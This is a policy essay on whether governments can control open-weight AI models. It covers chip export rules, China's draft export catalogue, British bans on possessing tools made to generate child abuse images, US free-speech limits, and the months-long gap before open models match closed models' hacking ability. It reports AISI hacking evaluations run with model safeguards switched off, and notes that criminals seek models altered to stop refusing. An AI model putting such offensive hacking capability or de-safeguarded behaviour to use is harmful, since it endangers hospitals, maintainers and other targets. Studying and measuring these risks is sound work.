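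Compressing a model reduces the number of chips needed to run it. K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, the published size of K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built from K3. Dividing the size of K3's files by that number gives about 4.5 bits per parameter, so K3 is already quite compressed. At 2 bits per parameter, it would take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on one server, but it would make more mistakes and might lose its hacking skills.

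A patient user can also do without some of the accelerators. Chinese laboratories often use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network is active at any moment. The user can keep the inactive parts in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper, and accept slower answers. The delay would be a nuisance for a customer-service chatbot but may hardly matter to someone searching a copied program for flaws overnight.

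Newer models may also need less hardware for the same ability. Z.AI says its GLM-5.4, released in November with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two to three trillion, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. If the company's claim is right, a model of K3's class could run on about a quarter of the chips.

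| Model | Size of the weights | 141-gigabyte chips needed to store them |
|---|---|---|
| K3 as published | 1,560 GB | 12 |
| K3 compressed to 2 bits per parameter | 700 GB | 5 |
| A model with 750 billion parameters, as compressed as K3 | 418 GB | 3 |

Hardware controls are therefore strongest on the day a large model comes out, and weaken as people compress it and smaller models catch up. They still have some value because they give defenders time while only well-funded groups can run the model privately. In the worked example, hardware controls lower s, the surviving share of the harm, but s rises again later.

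### Cutting off the computing for the next model

The US has tightened control over hardware, though its aim is to slow Chinese developers, not to stop people from running their models. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described growing congressional interest in restricting remote access to advanced chips. A Commerce Department rule on such access took effect on 19 November. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), it applies to some foreign data centres if they supply a lot of advanced computing to firms based in China or another restricted jurisdiction. Some operators that already provide these services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

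*США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026) reports that the controls apply to computing power comparable to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the sixteen chips that can hold K3 are about 2% of that amount, and the 64 that Moonshot recommends are about 9%. Even a Chinese company could run K3 abroad and stay well below the limit. The rule isn't aimed at criminal groups based outside the restricted jurisdictions, however many chips they rent.

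A threshold of sixteen chips would cover private copies of K3, but it would also cover many ordinary businesses, hospitals and universities. Cloud companies would have to check all these customers to find a few criminals, and the next compressed model might run on fewer than sixteen chips.

The rule may delay future releases. Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas access, and that Kimi K4 might not arrive until about mid-2027. Z.AI had planned to release the roughly three-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 in November, but one source thought the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

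These estimates come from unnamed people, and the one for Moonshot assumes a complete loss of access. Z.AI's model was late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, so the new rule caused at most part of the delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation affect smaller updates sooner, while limits on computing mainly affect the large training runs behind flagship models.

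Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. If it can, the US will have slowed its rivals for a while and given them a reason to stop relying on American chips.

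Slowing Chinese releases could still help with open-weight risk by lengthening NTIA's "policymaking runway" and weakening the argument that American caution is pointless. But the rule delays harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and it doesn't affect models that are already public.

### China's draft export rules

The Chinese government could stop a Chinese developer before it publishes a model. In July 2026, regulators led by the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) were reportedly discussing tighter export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. On 16 October, MOFCOM and the science ministry published a draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports.

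Under the draft, companies would need a licence to export the core technology of the largest or strongest models. ChinaTalk (2026) explains that this includes the weights, and that meeting any one of three conditions is enough:

- Training the model took at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- The model ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations, whether for overall performance or for something narrower, such as safety or how much people use it.

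As of 20 October, no Chinese model was estimated to have reached the first threshold, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four Chinese models, including K3, exceeded the second threshold. A developer could stay under the second threshold by building a smaller model, and if GLM-5.4 is as good as Z.AI claims, size is already a poor guide to ability. The third condition might cover such a model, but the draft doesn't specify which ranking would determine that.

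The draft makes a large allowance for open models. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a ministry spokesman explained how the draft would treat different ways of taking a model abroad.

| How the model reaches people abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Its weights are already public | Outside the controls |
| The developer newly publishes restricted weights | Licence needed, but granted automatically |
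| The developer installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| The developer installs it at other sites abroad | Licence needed |
| People use it through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |

The Chinese draft controls the movement of model weights but does not restrict hosted use. The US did nearly the reverse in June, when it treated foreigners' use of Fable 5 as an export even though the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. The Chinese approach makes more sense if the concern is losing control of a model, since a developer can still shut down a hosted service.

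An automatic licence would rarely stop a release, but officials would learn of it beforehand. Some models might not get a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists technologies that the draft would prohibit outright, including AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure and models trained on what China calls "core data". The draft would restrict, rather than prohibit, tools that help find software flaws. It isn't clear how officials would classify a general-purpose model that can both write such code and help find flaws.

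The catalogue was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Comments closed on 15 November, and in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) Yulchon expects the government to settle the final scope afterwards. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat the promised exemptions and automatic licences as if they were in force.

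One part, which has applied since 16 October, requires companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies, for example by licensing them to users abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal cite licensing model weights as an example. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, but Akin considers the scope of the duty unsettled.

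Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which has well over two trillion parameters, in early November, while this requirement was in force. The draft hasn't stopped open releases so far. It may have sped some up, because ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology rewards developers who publish before the rules become final. There is no evidence that this was Moonshot's reason, and K3 had gone from launch to open weights about as quickly in July.

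Columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't cutting off its open models but is making clear that it can. Webster thinks it always could, through law or other means. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead officials to use that power, because the state already watches Chinese platforms closely, but a serious threat to Chinese computer systems might. To keep a model from attackers, Beijing would have to refuse permission before the developer uploaded the weights, because its draft controls don't cover published technology.

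## Image generators and the criminal bans on possessing them

A government can act against private copies of a published model by making it a crime to possess one. The United Kingdom passed such a law in April 2026 for AI tools made to produce child sexual abuse images. By then people had been misusing open image generators for more than three years, and the best-known one was on private computers all over the world.

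### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion is a family of open-weight models that turn written descriptions into images. According to IEEE Spectrum, the AI company Runway created version 1.5 with funding from Stability AI. Stability AI was withholding it, partly because of worries about illegal use, when Runway published it in October 2022. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, then dropped the request.

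The weights take up about 4 gigabytes and run on an ordinary gaming computer. Kimi K3's weights are nearly 400 times larger. Controls on rented chips can limit the use of K3 to some extent, but they are useless against a model this small.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, the public collection of more than five billion captioned images that developers had drawn on for Stable Diffusion's training data. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), he reported many hundreds of matches with child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that the authorities already knew about. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the collection, took it offline.

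Cleaning the data could not repair models that developers had already trained on it, and might not have prevented the misuse either. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* quotes Thiel's paper as cautioning that the illegal images didn't necessarily change the models' output drastically, though they probably had some influence.

Thiel therefore wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering versions of the older model for download (Fortune, 2023). It stayed on its main Hugging Face page for another eight months. According to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024), Runway removed it on 29 August 2024 and called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. Runway may have acted because of Thiel's report, but it didn't say so.

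Version 1.5 had by then been public for 22 months. Its licence allowed anyone to pass it on, and other users soon put a copy on Hugging Face under a different account. Stability AI had filtered the training data of later versions more strictly, but people who disliked the change could keep using version 1.5.

### What the counts can show

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, publishes the most widely quoted counts of those generated by AI. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), gives a total of more than 15,000 images and videos for 2024 and 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives separate figures for still images in 2025 and early 2026.

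| Period | AI-generated still images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,512 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not reported |

The 2024 figures are calculated from the published totals, assuming that all the totals count the same thing. If they do, the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again. The IWF is right that it found more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but 2025 was a low year to compare with.

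The trend also depends on whether one counts reports or images, since one report can concern a single image or thousands. Briefly's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools* puts the number of reports at 199 in 2024 and 426 in 2025, more than double, while still images seem to have declined. Totals like these depend heavily on where the analysts look. In a 2023 study, IWF analysts confirmed nearly 3,000 illegal images from one month on one forum, about two thirds of the count for the whole of 2025.

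The published totals don't include what people keep on their own computers, and they may miss the most realistic AI images, which can be mistaken for photographs. They also don't separate images made with open models from those made with closed ones. The figures are good evidence that the problem is large and that video has become a much bigger part of it, but poor evidence about the effect of any one model or law.

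The case against open models is still stronger here than for most other misuse. Kapoor and colleagues had already found that open models add considerable risk in a related abuse, fake sexual images of real people.

### The British offence

British law has treated realistic computer-generated images of this kind as illegal for decades, according to Mondaq's *AI‑Generated Indecent Images*. But people could legally own and sell models that offenders had adapted to produce them, and the government's factsheet describes sellers making significant profits.

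Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 closes the gap in England and Wales, and parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. It bans making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in helping to create them. It also bans possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can apply to a file of weights and to a website that runs the model for customers. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

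Prosecutors have to prove the purpose for which someone made or adapted the tool, but not that the accused intended to create an image. A person accused of possessing or supplying the tool has a defence if they prove that they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Another defence protects someone who received the tool without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

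People working to prevent or investigate crime have a defence, as do the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom. A company that stores users' files commits no offence if it didn't know what a file was and removes it promptly after finding out. Managers who consent to a company's offence, or knowingly ignore it, are also guilty.

Independent testing needed separate legal permission. OpenAI could legally retrain gpt-oss to answer dangerous biology questions and measure the result, but a British developer that tried a comparable worst-case test on an image generator would have been creating illegal images. The new Act lets ministers authorise suitable organisations to possess the banned tools for testing, but ministers must make regulations first. In late October, UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 Work packages before Parliament* (2026) listed only one item,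 which was not about these regulations.

The offence may not be in force yet. Under the Act's commencement section, it begins only on a day that ministers choose, and the official text still marked it as "prospective" on 25 August 2026. Work on a related offence seems further along. On 15 October the Home Office published police guidance on tools that make fake nude images of people, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

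### Laws in the EU and the United States

The EU's new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images apply from 2 December 2026. They are part of the AI Act, which places no duties on private, non-professional users, so the bans don't make it a crime to keep a copy of such a system at home.

US federal law focuses on the images, including computer-generated ones that people can't tell from photographs of real children or that are legally obscene. Most states have similar laws. Texas also has an AI law, in force since January 2026, that forbids developing or distributing an AI system "with the sole intent" of producing such material. The state's attorney general enforces it through civil penalties.

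| Law | What it forbids | Does it reach private copies? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| British tool offence | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made for this purpose | Yes, if police find them | Passed in April 2026, with no start date by 25 August |
| EU AI Act bans | AI systems that generate the images | Not copies that people use privately at home | Apply from 2 December 2026 |
| Texas AI law | Developing or distributing a system with this sole intent | No | In force |
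| US federal law | The images themselves | It reaches images but leaves the model alone | In force, with a dispute over private possession |

The word "sole" makes the Texas law much easier to avoid than the British one, because a seller could claim that a model also produces legal pornography. The British offence omits the word, which gives prosecutors more latitude but leaves courts to decide how to treat a tool adapted for two purposes.

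In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national AI law. According to *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (treeofwoe, 2026), the proposal would let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" child-protection laws, even where AI generated the material. It is less clear whether this would protect state laws written specifically for AI systems.

### What a possession ban changes

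A criminal ban on possession is the closest the law can come to recalling published weights. The EU can order a developer to recall a model, but the developer can't retrieve other people's copies. A possession ban requires everyone with a copy to delete it, including people the developer doesn't know about.

This applies even to someone who got the file legally. The same British Act bans possession of certain violent and incestuous pornography from 6 November 2026, and official guidance on that ban treats possession as a continuing act. Anyone with a banned image had to delete it before that date, according to The Indian Express' *UK to ban porn depicting strangulation, incest from November 6* (2026). The tool offence would presumably apply in the same way to a model downloaded in 2024.

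Hosts have the strongest reason to comply with these bans, because they can no longer plead ignorance once someone tells them what a file is. A charity or police force could therefore get a model removed by sending a well-documented notice. Meta, by contrast, had to rely on a doubtful copyright claim when it tried to get copies of LLaMA removed.

The tool offence also helps the police, mainly when they find an adapted model but no images, or catch a seller who supplies only the model. In some of those cases they could act before anyone had made an image. The offence adds little against someone like Hugh Nelson, whom a court in Bolton jailed for 18 years in October 2024, before the new Act, for offences that included making such images with AI software. Making or distributing the images already carries a sentence of up to ten years.

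To enforce a ban on possessing an image generator, police still have to find the copy. Police in England and Wales arrest about 1,000 people a month for online child sexual offences, according to UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, which relays a Guardian report. The government's factsheet estimates that up to 840,000 people in the UK have a sexual interest in children. A year's arrests equal about 1.4% of that upper figure. Many of those people may never commit an offence, so an actual offender's risk of arrest is probably higher, but most private copies will go undetected.

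Officers quoted in the same report expected compliance with the pornography ban to be difficult to monitor. The head of their unit wanted to concentrate on distributors. The same strategy would suit the ban on models, because one seller can supply hundreds of buyers and has to advertise.

The Act also lets border officers make a traveller unlock their devices if the officers reasonably suspect the traveller of carrying abuse images. A scan then takes about 15 seconds, but it recognises only images already in a police database. It would miss new images, and it would also miss adapted models unless police added fingerprints for them. A traveller who refuses to unlock a device without a good reason faces arrest and a full search of the device, which might find a model.

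Prosecutors can't use the offence until ministers bring it into force, so nobody can yet measure what the ban achieves, and the rise in the IWF's figures in early 2026 doesn't show that it failed. The apparent fall in still images in 2025 is not proof that Runway's removal of version 1.5 succeeded, since copies remained available and the number of videos rose sharply that year.

Tools adapted for this crime have almost no lawful use, so a ban that exempts testers and police is worthwhile even if it prevents only a small share of the harm.

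The ban does less to solve the problem of timing, because the Act came three and a half years after the release of version 1.5. A late ban can still prevent some later offences, since this harm consists of many separate crimes, but it does nothing for the people already abused. For a harm that might come in a single catastrophe, a ban that took three and a half years could come far too late.

### Models that nobody made for a crime

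Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably falls outside the British offence, because Runway made it to produce images of all kinds and the government says it isn't targeting AI developers. The offence therefore covers less than Thiel asked for in 2023, when he wanted hosts to stop offering the original model. It bans some models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5, but a skilled offender can make another from the original.

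The same approach could work for other models adapted to one crime, and Britain may not need a new law for some of them. The Fraud Act 2006 already makes it an offence to possess an article for use in fraud, and an "article" includes a program or data. A language model fine-tuned and sold for writing scam messages could plausibly qualify.

Possession bans are harder to apply to general models such as Kimi K3, because a bank, a student and a ransomware gang could all have identical files. Prosecutors would have to show what the owner intended, using messages, purchases or records of earlier attacks. That evidence would often be enough to charge the person with conspiracy or an attempted crime, so possession of the model would add little to the case. A law without the intent requirement would treat the bank and the student as criminals, as Senator Hawley's proposed import ban could do with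 people who download Chinese models.

A legislature might try to ban models that someone has deliberately altered so they no longer refuse requests. That rule would be clearer and would cover the versions criminals are likely to want. But researchers who study dangerous behaviour need models that won't block their work, and so do some defenders, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. They would need exemptions, and the British law shows how long those can take even when everyone agrees on the crime.

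American copyright law offers a more careful test. It restricts tools for breaking copy protection if they were designed mainly for that purpose, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for it. A similar test could cover a hacking model sold to criminals without restricting general models. It would therefore not address the concern behind most of the debate about open weights, that someone will later misuse a capable general model.

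### Free speech in the United States

The US Constitution limits what American legislators can copy from Britain. The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and courts haven't settled whether it protects model weights.

The argument that it does starts with a 1990s case about computer code. According to Lawfare, Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the State Department refused permission under export rules. A district court held that his source code was speech, just like the academic paper that described it, and that the government had unlawfully restrained its publication in advance. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion, so the case never became binding precedent.

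Programmers write and read source code, but nobody can read model weights in the same way. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that the government can restrict weights because of what they do, since they generally express nothing. Courts have accepted that reasoning for code. In 2001 a federal appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted the program's function.

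Salib (2024) takes a middle position, arguing that a model's answers are not the speech of its developer or its user, because neither of them conceived the answers. But people use models to help them speak, so a law that restricts models still burdens speech indirectly, and courts should review it, though less strictly than they would review censorship. Another Lawfare article argues instead that language models are models of expressive activity and have a strong claim to be "pure speech". On that view, the government would need a compelling reason for a restriction and would have to draft it narrowly.

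A ban on tools made for child abuse images might survive even that test, because it is narrow and has a compelling reason behind it, but a ban on possessing a general-purpose model would be much harder to defend.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. It made an exception for sexual images of children in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), partly because a possession ban encourages people to destroy them. In 2002, it struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child and weren't obscene.

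In 2024 prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing them at home, relying on *Stanley*, but let the charges of producing and distributing them go ahead. The government appealed. If a person can have a constitutional right to keep the images, a ban on keeping the model that made them may also be unconstitutional, at least if courts treat weights as speech. Courts would be more likely to uphold the ban if they treat weights as equipment, or if the model depends on images of real victims.

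For general models, American legislators are more likely to consider requiring a licence before publication than banning possession. Vagle proposes that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. In older film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required censors to decide promptly and justify any refusal, and it required quick access to a judge. Applied to weights, these rules would give officials a short deadline to test a model and make them prove their case for blocking it.

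With such protections, the government could not delay a decision on an application while it waited for better evidence, and a judge might allow the release of a model that officials still considered dangerous. But without them, a court could strike down the law after developers had spent months obeying it, and developers could then publish every model the law had held back.

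## Cyber defence in the months before open models catch up

Withdrawal orders, sanctions and possession bans are meant to control who has a model. Defensive adaptation means making people and institutions harder to harm, on the assumption that anyone might have it. If a hospital has repaired its software before criminals get a model that can break into it, it matters much less that the model cannot be recalled. Computer security is a good test of this approach because closed models have so far gained new hacking skills some months before open ones. In 2026 Anthropic used that interval to give selected defenders a head start.

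### Preparing instead of recalling

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. The paper compares this to climate policy, in which governments cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

One of their examples is a criminal who uses a model to write personalised emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its computers. The company and the state can respond in three ways:

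- They can make the attack harder or riskier to attempt, by keeping staff contact details private or by making punishment more likely.
- They can make it less likely to succeed, by training staff to spot such emails and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
- They can limit the damage afterwards. A weapons manufacturer could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files can't trust them.

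These measures work even if nobody knows which model the criminal used, and they work as well against a private copy as against a hosted one. In the worked example, they lower s, the share of the harm that remains.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread. She thinks governments can restrict the most advanced models, because few developers can afford to build them. Restricting a fixed level of capability is much harder, since the cost of reaching it keeps falling. She compares this to a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land.

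NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway" and wanted officials to use it partly to decide on restrictions, whereas Toner wants to use it to build defences. She would lengthen it by delaying wide release and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. She also admits that the interval may be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking.

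In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that the main defences have to be outside the model. A model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, so email filters, browsers and operating systems have to stop the attack. In a 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they estimate that restricting models gains a few months at most. They want governments to spend on protecting schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies, which they consider poorly defended. They add that a country that relies on restriction alone will suffer more if someone finds a much cheaper way to train models.

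They count it as an advantage that resilience places no burden on AI companies. But the burden still falls on someone, often a hospital or an unpaid programmer who had no say in the release. They also admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. That is a serious weakness in a plan with a deadline of a few months.

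### How far behind the open models are

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The 18 easiest suit a technical person with little security experience, and the eight hardest normally need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that it later used to test Kimi K3. It then looked for the earlier closed model that each open model most resembled.

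| Test | Open model | Closest closed model | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None, as it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, based on the results for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months.

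The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. $1,000 would therefore buy 11 attempts with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far on each run, and extra attempts don't make it more capable, but they help an attacker who needs only one success among hundreds of weak targets.

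AISI had only a few simulated networks, so it treats the results from them as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks. When a model got stuck, AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

In April 2026 the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The most important caveat is AISI's warning that it couldn't predict from its July estimate whether open models would follow as quickly.

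More recent estimates are similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index of hacking tests from the research organisation Epoch AI. The open model GLM-5.3 scored as well on that index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, describes a test of long attacks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved parts of the test in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later.

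Open models may also have caught up with the April jump. Moonshot reported an ExploitBench score for Kimi K3.1 Pro that nearly matched those of leading closed American models in July. The model's weights came out almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. One self-reported score isn't conclusive, but it fits the other estimates.

Meanwhile, closed models have improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a badly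 configured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Even so, the result is a warning about what open models may be able to do in 2027.

### What early access achieved

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to defenders, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports about 50 initial partners. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports around 40, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, CrowdStrike and Google.

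On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it looked for organisations whose software many others depend on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

In the first month or so, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 400 of them, along with 1,600 less serious bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. These counts come from Anthropic and its partners, and some sceptics dismissed as marketing the idea of a model too dangerous to release.

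Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. The model rated 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had claimed. Anthropic therefore expected the scan to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws in all.

Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought it had missed some unannounced repairs. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

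Repairs go faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. In three weeks, companies used Anthropic's Claude Security product to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They did this with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on public sale. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to the companies repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer.

By October, Anthropic had found about 29,000 possible flaws in open-source code but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes Anthropic's response, a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once.

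That shifts work from Anthropic's staff to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess by 6 November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine were still undecided. One project is too few to judge how accurate the reports are in general, but sorting through false alarms takes time away from repairing software.

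Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the open-source scan. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses the 2 November version, which has a total of 37,966 possible flaws and lists 7,349 of them individually. Removing duplicates and withdrawn reports leaves 5,276. Of these, maintainers had received reports of 4,866 that were not marked as fixed, Anthropic had yet to report 193, and only 217 were marked as fixed. Since 8 September, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 possible flaws and 15 fixes to the ledger.

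At that rate, clearing the 4,866 would take almost 49 years. That is implausibly long, which suggests that the ledger misses many repairs. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number of repairs in the ledger. The ledger also leaves out whatever Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. But even if maintainers had made five times as many repairs as the ledger shows, nearly four fifths of the flaws reported to them would still be open.

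### Whether repairs fit into the gap

A gap of 4 to 7 months is roughly 120 to 210 days. The time a single repair takes looks short by comparison.

| Stage | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Maintainers write a patch for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | Two weeks on average |
| A very large company installs a critical patch | Over 40 days on average |
| The finder keeps an unpatched flaw secret | 90 days by convention |
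| The finder keeps details secret after a patch comes out early | About 45 days by convention |

The estimate for large companies comes from an executive at the software company Red Hat, quoted in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*. Writing and installing a patch would take about 54 days in total, well within the gap before open models catch up. The two-week average for writing a patch is probably too low, though, because it leaves out flaws that no one had patched yet.

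The larger problem is the queue, because a flaw may wait months for someone to check it before the 54 days begin. Suppose the next open model will be able to find 4,000 serious flaws, which is close to Anthropic's projection for open-source code, and maintainers can repair 400 a month. If the model arrives in five months, half the flaws will still be there. Doubling the gap to ten months would give maintainers time to fix them all, and so would doubling the rate of repair. Finding another 10,000 flaws during those five months would not help if nobody had time to fix them.

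Even repairing half of the flaws gives most organisations little protection. In another invented example, a company depends on ten programs, each with one flaw that an open model could find. If maintainers have repaired half of all such flaws at random, the chance that all ten programs are safe is 0.5 to the power 10, or about 0.1%. That chance rises to 35% if they have repaired 90% of the flaws, and to 90% if they have repaired 99%. Other layers of security may stop an attacker who exploits one flaw, but s can remain high long after most of the flaws have been repaired.

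Some systems never get repaired. TechTarget notes that some critical open-source projects have no maintainers, and a machine that nobody updates stays vulnerable even after a patch exists. More time before open models catch up helps these systems only if someone uses it to replace or disconnect them. Otherwise, a published model will still work against them years later.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises taking old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly, and dealing with flaws in other connected systems within hours. That is much faster than 40 days. Disconnecting old systems is also harder for a hospital than for a bank, since a hospital that disconnects an old scanner may have to send patients elsewhere.

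Companies are investing in patching, which is the bottleneck. In May Red Hat and IBM announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches. Chainguard, a smaller company, committed $50 million and 100 engineers, and wants to look after projects that no one else maintains. If this work reduces the backlog of unpatched flaws, it will do more good than another model that finds flaws.

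### Does openness favour defenders?

In an open letter that Microsoft published on 24 July 2026, companies argued that open models help cyber defence. According to CBS News, they wrote that such models let people find and repair vulnerabilities, and that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities".

Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement from Anthropic. He agreed with much of the letter and said he had never wanted to ban open-weight models. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. His main example was biology, where he expected defences to take years. He wanted developers to test every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed, so that evidence could settle the matter.

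The two sides are closer on software than this exchange suggests. In June Anthropic had written that it hoped to give defenders a permanent advantage, which only makes sense if strong models can help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Both sides want defenders to have such models, but they disagree about whether defenders should get them first.

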